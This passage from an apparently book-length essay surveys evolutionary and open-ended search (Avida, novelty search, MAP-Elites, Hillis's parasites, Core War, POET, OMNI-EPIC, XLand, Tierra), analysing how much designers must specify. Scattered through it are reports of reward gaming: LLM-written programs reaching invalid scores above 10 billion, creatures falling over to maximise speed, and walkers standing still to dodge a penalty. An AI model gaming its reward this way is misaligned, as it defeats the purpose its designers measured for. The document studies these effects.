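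It is also unclear whether inspection improved the search. Without it, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion, which are invalid. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. After the runs, the researchers discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as with inspection. They write that inspection helped the stronger model, but their table shows no gain in the best valid score. The weaker model's results were slightly worse with inspection, which used part of the budget. Discarding scores above a simple upper limit worked as well here, though it would not catch a program whose circles overlapped by a tiny amount, and for many problems nobody knows such a limit.

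Guo and colleagues' system also tries to refute each candidate, for example by searching for a counterexample or testing unusual inputs. When they removed this step, the average score on six tasks fell from 77 to 36. The scale exaggerates small differences because the best version of the system gets 100 on each task and the worst gets 0. The full system did better than the version without refutation on four tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. The result is encouraging but needs independent confirmation, because they tested only their own design.

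Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee because it covers every case instead of a sample. Georgiev and his co-authors used it for Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite grid that contain a complete line in every direction. They scored each program by the average size of the sets it built for many large primes, and smaller sets scored better. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for every prime p that is one more than a multiple of 4. Its size is at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, which for p = 5 is 53 of the 125 points. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

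This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand. A formal proof also establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. Even a proof that Bérczi's continuous rank kept falling for every singularity would not have shown that the blow-ups end.

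## Experiments on rewarding intermediate steps and novelty

When a score gives an evolutionary search too little guidance, designers usually add rewards for partial progress. For Toffoli's camera, a designer who doesn't already know how to build a camera would have to choose a whole series of intermediate forms to reward. Several experiments have tested whether evolution needs such rewards and how much a designer has to know to supply them. Other experiments removed the goal from the score.

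### Evolving EQU in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, where self-copying programs earn extra processor time by computing logic functions. The hardest function on the list was EQU ("equals"). To earn the reward for EQU, a program must read two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ, with every bit correct.

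Avida has only one logic instruction, nand, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Programs have to build every other logic function from nand and instructions that read, move and output data. EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

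They doubled the reward for each additional nand operation that a function requires:

| Function | Nand operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, A OR NOT B | 2 | 4 |
| OR, A AND NOT B | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply. A program that computes all eight simpler functions therefore gets 2^20 (about a million) times the processor time of an equally long program that computes none, and computing EQU as well multiplies that by 32.

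Each run started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but compute nothing. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of them blanks that mutations could overwrite. No single mutation could give this ancestor even the simplest function. After the equivalent of about 16,000 ancestral generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU.

The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. These populations tried more genotypes than the first set, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their genomes stayed smaller and they reproduced faster. The instruction set, mutation rates, run length and reward for EQU were the same in both sets, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra rewards. If those rewards made no difference, a gap this large in how many populations evolved EQU would arise by chance less than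 once in 200 million experiments.

It also took less planning than you would expect from Toffoli's argument. The researchers had rewarded nearly every function of one or two inputs, without picking out a route to EQU. To test whether any of these functions was essential, they removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler ones at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 per cent). When every function earned a reward, the figure was 46 per cent, but the difference could have been due to chance. So the designers had to know what kind of task the intermediate steps would be, but not which steps were needed or in what order. Few problems come with such a short and complete list of simpler tasks, though, and we can't tell from the experiment how many rewards could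 have been removed before EQU stopped evolving.

### Harmful mutations on the way

Because Avida records every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could trace the line of descent in one successful population. EQU first appeared 111 steps from the original program, counting only generations in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

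Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these two removed the program's ability to compute NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the first program that computed EQU, and the program could no longer compute EQU. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. An algorithm that rejects every copy worse than its parent, as the (1+1) EA does, would have blocked those three paths to EQU.

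The rewards worked partly because the functions share instructions. In the same population, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions. EQU required 35 of them, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one function that the parent program had.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that builds on simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That seems right about biology, but an engineer still has to find simpler tasks that use some of the same mechanisms as the one they care about.

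### Training in stages

In Avida, all the rewards were available from the start, and programs could earn them in any order. In incremental evolution, the designer first selects for an easy version of the task, then switches to harder versions as the population improves.

In a standard example from 1997, Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to control an agent that had to catch moving prey. Networks evolved directly on the hard version of the task tended to settle on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, that caught some prey but didn't amount to pursuit. They got more effective and more general hunters by starting with easy prey and gradually increasing its speed and head start. The method also relied on a particular source of variation. At each change of task, the algorithm searched for modifications to the best network so far, so even a population that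 had lost most of its variety could adapt.

For prey capture, the stages are easy to think of. Speed and head start are numbers that the designer can turn up, and chasing slow prey is obviously practice for chasing fast prey. Many tasks have no such dial. The designer has to know which easier task develops a skill that the harder one will use, how large a jump the population can survive, and when to make it. A badly chosen schedule can do worse than training on the final task throughout. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call incremental evolution "difficult and ad hoc", and they doubt that anyone can work out the stages in advance for an ambitious goal. (POET, a later system, generates its training environments automatically.)

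Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon alternated between goals instead of moving from easy to hard. In their best-known experiment, they evolved circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and changed the goal every 20 generations. One goal was (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), and the other was (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). Both goals use the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine the results. The circuits evolved a separate module for each XOR, so they could switch goals by changing the final stage. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal were usually less modular.

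*Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) counted the generations that random populations needed to reach a given goal, and found that changing the goal over time could make evolution much faster. The speedup was greatest when successive goals shared subproblems. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) then studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

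The speed-up occurred only "in certain cases", which the designer has to create. To write the second goal, the designer must know that the first consists of two XORs and a final combination. This requires less knowledge than wiring the circuit, but that knowledge is still missing when nobody knows what the parts of a solution are.

### How novelty search works

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), Lehman and Stanley first described a method that rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates, whether or not it is any closer to the goal. They proposed this instead of looking for the intermediate steps.

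The designer begins by choosing a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it ended up. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It compares each new candidate's description with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates.
2. It finds the k most similar descriptions and averages their distances from the new one. This average is the candidate's novelty.
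3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, it adds the candidate to the archive.
4. It breeds from the candidates with the highest novelty.

Lehman and Stanley measured distance in the maze as the square of the straight-line distance. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots ended at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A new robot that ends at (1,1) is at a squared distance of 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty, the average of the two, is 1. A robot that ends at (6,8) is at squared distances of 85 and 89 from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 87, and the algorithm will breed from it. If many of its descendants end up near the same spot, their novelty falls and selection moves on. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already exhausted.

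The goal doesn't enter into any of these calculations. The algorithm checks each candidate against it only to know when to stop.

Walking shows why rewarding novelty might work. Sims's creatures maximised their speed by growing tall and falling over. A search for novelty rewards falling over only until there are no new ways to fall. After that, a creature has to stay up for a while to do anything new. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search evolved simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

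### The maze experiments

Their maze robots had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. A neural network controlled each robot, and an existing algorithm, NEAT, evolved the networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding connections. NEAT selected robots for ending close to the goal in one set of runs and for novelty in the other, with all other settings the same.

Both mazes had dead ends that ran close to the goal. A robot stuck in one scores well on distance, and can improve only by taking a route that at first lowers its score. Distance is therefore a deceptive objective, like the trap functions, but here the deception is easy to show in a drawing.

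The last two rows of the table come from *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which includes a separate comparison on harder mazes. The other rows come from Lehman and Stanley.

| Maze | Solved by novelty | Solved by distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
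| Very hard | 85 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Extremely hard | 48 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

(Lehman and Stanley also give the figure of 3 as 4 in a later passage. It makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Novelty search and selection on distance both always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for selection on distance. Choosing parents at random solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, and selecting on distance did no better. Since random selection did so badly, novelty search can't have succeeded merely by exploring at random.

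As in the Avida experiments, the researchers changed only what selection rewards, and the search went from succeeding in almost no runs to succeeding in almost all of them. Unlike in Avida, they did not specify the useful intermediate steps.

### The argument against objectives

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley draw a much wider conclusion from these results: the more ambitious the objective, the less informative the score. Most fitness functions measure closeness to a goal. Selection on closeness discards whatever doesn't look closer, so it reaches the goal only if nearly every step on some route looks like progress. This may be true for a modest goal, but an ambitious goal is further away, and its early stepping stones are less like the finished product. Lehman and Stanley argue that better search algorithms don't solve the problem, because they still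 follow the same misleading score, and that carefully designed stages don't either, because the designer would need to know the stepping stones. On this view, someone with a sufficiently ambitious goal might do better to ignore it and collect whatever is new.

In Lenski and colleagues' list of functions, XOR outputs a 1 exactly where EQU outputs a 0. If they had scored programs by the number of correct bits for EQU, a program that computed XOR would have got 0 out of 32, while one that printed only zeros would have averaged 16. Yet XOR is the closest function on the list to EQU, since inverting its output with one more nand operation gives EQU. The experimenters avoided this problem by rewarding XOR as an ability in its own right.

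Visitors to the website Picbreeder breed pictures by choosing the ones they like as parents, and one of the pictures they bred looks like a skull. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Kenneth Stanley describes an attempt to evolve the skull again by scoring pictures on their resemblance to it. He calls the results after 30,000 generations "terrible". He argues that a better measure of resemblance would have made them worse, because the pictures that led to the skull didn't look like one; visitors had kept them for other reasons.

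This is good evidence that closeness to the goal can be a bad guide, but weaker evidence for ignoring the goal. The skull became a target only after visitors had found it, so it was bound to be something that undirected breeding can reach. There may be many other pictures that Picbreeder's visitors would never have found, however long they continued. A designer who wants one particular thing needs to know how often an undirected search would find it, and the skull example doesn't show this.

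The EQU experiment also counts against the broad version of Lehman and Stanley's argument. Lenski and colleagues had a definite goal and gave the largest reward for reaching it. Their other rewards worked because they were for simpler abilities, not for resemblance to the goal. I'd conclude, more narrowly than Lehman and Stanley do, that closeness to a distant goal is often a poor score, but that it's possible to design a good score with a goal in mind.

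### What novelty search still needs from the designer

Novelty search failed most clearly in the unenclosed maze. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 for selection on distance. A robot could now earn novelty by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about walls. In the enclosed maze, the outer walls had helped guide the search, because the only new places left to reach were further along the corridors.

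Novelty search can work well even with a long behaviour description. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run, giving a description of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. They suggest this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which tend to produce simple behaviour, so the search finds simple variations before chaotic ones. If they are right, the result is partly due to NEAT's way of representing networks.

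Very coarse descriptions also worked. The researchers laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. The worst grid, four squares by four, took about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as exact positions. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal hurt most. The algorithm then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, and it couldn't tell a stepping stone from a dead end.

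These results support the objection that a behaviour description is itself a specification. With the same maze, robots and algorithm, one description gave 39 successes in 40 runs and another gave 11. Lehman and Stanley accept much of this. They write that the novelty measure "must be fitted to the domain", and they described each robot by its final position because the task was to reach a certain place. Had they used average speed, for example, there would have been little reason to expect any robot to reach the goal.

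Still, this specification requires less of the designer than a good fitness function would. The designer only had to know that position matters, not the route, the dead ends or even the location of the goal. But the designer also has to recognise a solution when one turns up, and novelty search doesn't help with that. Recognising a solution is trivial for a maze, but it was most of the work for Bérczi's ranking functions.

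### MAP-Elites

Novelty search doesn't select for quality, so it can keep a bad walker as easily as a good one if both move in new ways. MAP-Elites, introduced by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in 2015, combines a behaviour description with an ordinary score. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that kind of behaviour. The algorithm repeatedly picks an occupied cell, mutates the candidate in it, and measures the features and score of the result. The new candidate goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower score.

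Candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. In a maze, a robot that has moved away from the goal along the correct route can survive, because robots in a dead end occupy a different cell.

Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and a colleague used the method in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by the share of time that each leg touched the ground, and built a map of about 13,000 gaits in simulation. When they damaged the real robot, it tried promising gaits from the map and in under two minutes found one that worked. The variety was valuable in itself and not just as a way of reaching one goal, because a single best gait would have been useless if it relied on the broken leg.

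*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) tests whether deceptive problems need an explicit reward for diversity. In maze experiments, the researchers split the ordinary score according to where the robot earned it. With four parts, each part counts the reward from one quarter of the maze, and the parts add up to the original score. The researchers chose parents by lexicase selection, which can favour a robot that does best in one region even if its total is poor. Performance improved as the number of parts rose, and lexicase selection beat MAP-Elites with 16 and 64 parts.

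So the objective contained enough information to solve the problem, once the algorithm stopped adding all the scores together. This counts against the claim that objectives themselves are to blame. However, both methods depended on someone knowing that location was what mattered, since the researchers split the score by location and MAP-Elites used the robot's final position as its behaviour description.

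Maze experiments still rely on that knowledge. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) runs novelty search on two mazes at once to see whether discoveries in one can help in the other, and it describes each robot by the two coordinates of its final position. Nobody has an equally obvious way to describe the behavior of a program that is supposed to become generally intelligent.

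## Experiments with evolving opponents and generated environments

When nobody can list the intermediate steps in advance, the training environment can change along with the candidates. In coevolution, the algorithm scores candidates against other evolving candidates or evolving tests. Some newer systems also generate the terrain, the tasks and the scoring rules. People then specify less of the environment by hand, but they still have to specify the process that generates it.

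### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks for lists of 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer comparisons are better, and people had reduced the lowest known number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

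Hillis first scored each network by the share of a random sample of test lists that it sorted correctly. He evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and the best network used 65 comparisons. He blamed two problems. The population settled on a few decent networks that couldn't improve without first getting worse, and after a few generations nearly all the networks passed nearly all the tests. If one network fails on 1 list in 1,000 and another on 2 in 1,000, both will get a perfect score on 20 random lists about 94 per cent of the time.

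He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the best known network. Each generation also took less computing time because a few well-targeted tests were enough.

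The improvement came from changing the tests, but the experiment is less controlled than the ones on EQU or mazes. Hillis reports the best result of each method but no success rates, and the runs with parasites could continue for tens of thousands of generations. He tried changing the tests without evolving them, but doesn't report how well that worked. He also supplied some of the solution by starting every network with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks share.

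Hillis could define a correct sorting network without coevolution, because a network that sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers. His parasites reduced the computation needed to evaluate networks and made it easier for evolution to improve them. Evolving tests for the programs that GenProg repaired would be harder, because a new input can't be used as a test until somebody knows the right output.

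### How coevolution goes wrong

A score against evolving opponents is relative. Scores stay flat if both sides improve at the same rate, but also if neither side improves. Biologists call the first case a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter needs a fixed measure, such as performance against a set of opponents that takes no part in the evolution.

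A search can also go in circles while every champion gets a perfect score. Suppose the candidates are rock, paper, scissors and a generalist that wins 60 per cent of its games against each of the others. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If each new champion is scored only against the previous one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each scores the maximum, but the search returns to rock after three rounds and never picks the generalist.

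| Candidate | Score against rock alone | Average score against rock, paper and scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last column shows the usual remedy, which is to keep an archive of past champions, often called a hall of fame, and test new candidates against all of them. Testing against the whole archive makes every evaluation take more computation, and each new opponent has less effect on a candidate's score as the archive grows.

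Selection also fails when one side gets too far ahead. If the parasites become so hard that one network passes 2 per cent of the tests and another passes 1 per cent, both will score zero on a set of ten tests about 74 per cent of the time, and selection then can't favour the better one. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this disengagement and proposes making the parasites less virulent, so that a test gets the highest fitness when networks fail it only some of the time. This worked in a simple model, and results with sorting networks suggested that it can help on practical problems.

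### Evolving programs to fight in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured both cycling and the effect of an archive in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior tries to crash its opponents, for instance by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to execute one. In a battle between two warriors, 2 points are available. The warriors earn points at the same rate while both are running, and if one crashes, the survivor gets the remaining points. A crash halfway through the battle gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5.

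A language model wrote the mutations, and MAP-Elites preserved variety by sorting warriors according to how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used. Removing this sorting made the results worse.

They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 96.3 per cent of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior could do so with only 27.9 per cent. Each had trained against a single opponent, and most generalized poorly to others.

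The researchers then ran the search in rounds, starting from 96 different human warriors. In each round they evolved a new champion against earlier champions, and they measured progress on a fixed set of 317 human warriors. The share of this set that a champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds. One of the better warriors, which they chose as an example, beat or tied with about 85 per cent. Later champions also came after more search, so the changing opponents may not explain all of the gain.

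Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Keeping all the earlier champions as opponents, instead of only the latest one, reduced these cycles by 77 per cent. But champions became more general on average even when they faced only the latest champion, so the cycling didn't prevent progress.

Core War suits coevolution because the only aim is to beat opponents, so the game's rules provide a sound fitness score. A designer who wants the evolved programs to have some other property would still have to show that winning requires it.

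### POET: evolving the obstacle course

In the sorting and Core War experiments, a candidate's task stayed the same while its tests or opponents changed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved the physical surroundings. POET maintains a population of obstacle courses, and pairs each with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then does three things over and over:

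1. It mutates courses whose walkers already score at least 200, changing numbers such as the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground. It tries a copy of the parent course's walker on each new course, and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). From the rest it favours those least like earlier courses. When the population is full, the oldest courses make way.
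2. It trains each walker on its own course. The method, called evolution strategies, scores 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network's weights towards the alterations that did well.
3. Every so often it tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, either at once or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

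Walkers earn points for moving forward, lose a few for tilting and effort, and lose 100 for falling over. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. The limits on difficulty in the first step have the same effect as less virulent parasites, because they remove courses on which every walker would fail.

The researchers took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each with the same training method. The best score on any of the five was 39.6. The new walkers had learned to approach the first serious obstacle and stand still, because that avoided the penalty for falling.

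The POET experiments also included a simple curriculum that started with flat ground and made the obstacles more like the target course's whenever the walker scored 200. It was given as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors. The curriculum often reached targets in the easiest class, but it fell well short of those in the hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

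When the researchers switched off transfer between courses, POET solved none of the hardest ones. About half of the attempts to find a better walker for a course succeeded. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved that walker back to the flat course, it replaced the kneeling one and went on to score 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

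Adding stumps is not an obvious way to improve walking on flat ground. These experiments all used the same network, training method and walking score, so they are strong evidence that the choice of training environments can decide whether a search succeeds. They also show that a sensible person can choose the wrong environments.

The comparison favours POET in two ways, though. First, the budget for the curriculum covers only the successful line of descent. A full run trains up to 20 walkers for as many as 25,200 steps each, or about 500,000 steps in total, and most of that work goes into courses that may never help with a given target. Second, and more importantly, the researchers picked the targets from courses that POET had already solved. The evidence from the Picbreeder skull has the same problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

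### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET could vary only a few numbers, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced those numbers with a small evolving neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can grow more complex over time and can in theory describe any landscape.

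That made it harder to measure the novelty of a course, which POET favours, because there was no longer a short list of features to compare. The researchers instead compared courses by how they rank the walkers. Suppose walkers A, B and C come last, second and first on flat ground. Their ranks, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, are (−0.5, 0, 0.5). A slightly bumpier course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from the flat one, however different it looks. If A walks with one leg raised, it may come first on a course with tall stumps. If C comes last there, the ranks become (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the course is at distance 1.41 from the flat one.

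This measure doesn't depend on knowledge of obstacle courses, so it could work in other domains. On the original problem, it took 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made measure to produce the same variety. A stricter test for transfers cut computation by about a fifth. Under this test, a visiting walker has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after a training step.

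To check whether a run was still producing anything new, the researchers counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers so far and that a walker later solved. In the original POET, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000. The researchers expect even this version to run out of new courses eventually, because the walker can physically cross only so many kinds of obstacle course.

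So the original version stalled because of how it encoded its environments. This gives some support to the rival view that the difficulty lies in representation, though here the representation was of the training environment rather than the candidates.

### Language models that write the tasks

Both versions of POET generate only obstacle courses, with one fixed score for walking. A system that could invent any task would need a way to avoid the endless tasks that an agent could learn but that add nothing, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. *OMNI* (2023) points out that nobody can define "interesting" precisely, and proposes asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because it has absorbed human judgements of this from text. Choosing tasks this way worked better than choosing them at random or only by how fast the agent was learning.

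Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the tasks as well. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads descriptions of some related tasks from an archive, including ones that agents failed to learn, and proposes a new task in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes the Python code for it, including the simulated world, the reward, the conditions for stopping and a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and gets up to five attempts.
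3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting.
4. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the task, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. If the success check passes, the task goes into the archive. If not, the language model revises the task, perhaps by making it easier. After repeated failures, the task enters the archive marked as failed.

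In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the language model rejected one as uninteresting. After agents learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving sections, the system generated a bridge with both. In longer runs without agent training, tasks were significantly more varied when the system had both its archive and its check for whether tasks were interesting than when it lacked either one.

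Another measure counts new tasks that agents solved and a language model rated as interesting. OMNI-EPIC did significantly better on it than versions without the archive or the judge. This result follows partly from the full system's design, since it also used a language model to pick interesting tasks.

The success check is the weakest part. In a study with 50 people, it matched human judgements of whether the agent had done the task 72.7 per cent of the time. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is less open to exploits than the reward because agents don't train on it. That's true within a single task, but the check also determines which tasks count as learned and which agents are used as starting points for later agents, so its mistakes can accumulate. The same language model also writes the code for both the reward and the check, so if it misinterprets the task, both may be wrong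 in the same way.

### Whether generated environments remove the specification problem

Each of these systems automates one part of the specification that people previously wrote, but still depends on another part written by hand.

| System | What the algorithm supplies | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hillis's parasites | Test lists | What counts as sorted, and the score for parasites |
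| POET | Sizes of obstacles, and the order of training | Kinds of obstacle, the walking score, limits on difficulty |
| Enhanced POET | The shape of the ground, and a measure of its novelty | The walking score, limits on difficulty |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, rewards and success checks | The simulator, the robot, the prompts and the choice of language model |

Designers still have to write a specification, but they now write it into the generator and the judge. This can save a great deal of work, because a generator written once produces any number of tasks. Limits on difficulty are also easier to write than a list of intermediate tasks.

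A faulty reward in one generated task may do little harm among hundreds of others, but a bias in the judge affects all of them. This bias is also harder to notice than a walker that stands still, because the only sign of it is that some tasks never appear.

OMNI-EPIC doesn't yet show that a language model can choose tasks that lead toward a particular goal. Its experiments used one physics simulator and mostly one simple robot with six actions. The researchers see the system as a step in Jeff Clune's wider programme of AI-generating algorithms because Python can in principle describe any environment that a computer can simulate. We don't yet know how much of that range a language model would explore usefully.

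### Whether variety makes agents more general

A varied set of environments doesn't by itself produce a general agent. Wang and colleagues found that walkers in Enhanced POET tended to specialise in their own kind of course. OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate specialist for each task, and gives no evidence that any of them generalises. Both systems divide the environments among a population of agents, so no single agent has to handle them all.

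DeepMind's XLand experiment trained each agent on many tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built a simulator that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for up to three players. They defined a few relations, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it, and built goals by combining these with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. A player gets a reward whenever its goal is satisfied, so a few relations are enough to specify a huge number of different reward functions.

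After training, an agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of Capture the Flag, which it had never played. It often used rough, general strategies, such as trying things until it met the goal. With about 30 minutes of further training, it could improve greatly on a new task, while agents trained on that task from scratch often failed completely.

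Variety wasn't enough here either, because training on a fixed mix of tasks failed. The researchers kept adjusting the mix in response to the agents' performance, and they found this much better than drawing tasks evenly from the whole range. All the tasks shared the same controls, physics and small set of objects, so the result shows generality only within one kind of world.

XLand is only partly an evolutionary experiment. Reinforcement learning trains the agents' networks using gradients, which are calculated directions of improvement. An evolutionary outer loop maintains a population of agents, adjusts the tasks so that the agents keep improving, and passes skills from each generation to the next. The agents also serve as each other's opponents and partners.

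*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used varied environments to learn the rule by which agents learn from experience, which is more general than a way of playing. One version, Disco57, outperformed human-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, trained on a more diverse set of environments and did better.

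This project relies on gradients even more than XLand does. Google DeepMind describes running hundreds of agents in parallel and improving the rule with meta-gradients, which measure how a small change in the rule would affect what the agents learn. The agents supply experience but don't compete to reproduce. The results are therefore evidence about training environments, but they provide little evidence about whether mutation and selection could find such a rule with a practical amount of compute.

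*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), which compares several ways of learning rules, notes that learned rules often have limited ability to transfer to new environments. The gain from Disco57 to Disco103 may not be due to variety, because the number of environments also increased. Isolating the effect of variety would require an experiment that changes only the variety and keeps the number of environments and the computing budget the same.

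## Observations of artificial ecosystems without a fitness function

POET and OMNI-EPIC generate their own environments but still score what each candidate does in them. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems to study them, have made worlds with no score. The inhabitants are programs or simulated animals. Their fitness is implicit, as in Avida, but these worlds usually have no list of rewarded functions. If such a world kept producing more capable inhabitants, its designers would have to write its rules but not a fitness function. A small change to those rules can completely change what evolves.

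### Tierra's parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to see how life diversifies once it can copy itself. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the simulated computer he built to study this. Memory in Tierra is the equivalent of space, and processor time is the equivalent of energy. The memory holds 60,000 instructions, and Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself.

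In ordinary machine code, almost any mutation breaks a program, so he designed a more forgiving language. It has only 32 instructions, and programs find pieces of code by pattern instead of by numerical address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest place marked with the complementary pattern, 1110.

Tierra's operating system gives each program a turn on the processor. A program can write only to its own memory and the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code. When memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and errors move a program up, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. Mutations are random bit flips that occur mostly during copying.

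Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The ancestor marks its own end with 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100, so a single bit flip can turn the second mark into the first. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring can't reproduce alone, but when they are near an intact program, they find its copying routine and run it to copy themselves.

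Ray designed neither these parasites nor the programs that evolved after them. In some runs, hosts of 79 instructions evolved that resisted the parasites, and then parasites of 51 instructions that got around the resistance. Other programs became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they reset its processor so that it copied them from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, then gave way to programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions evolved that sat between two of these programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

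### What Tierra's rules selected for

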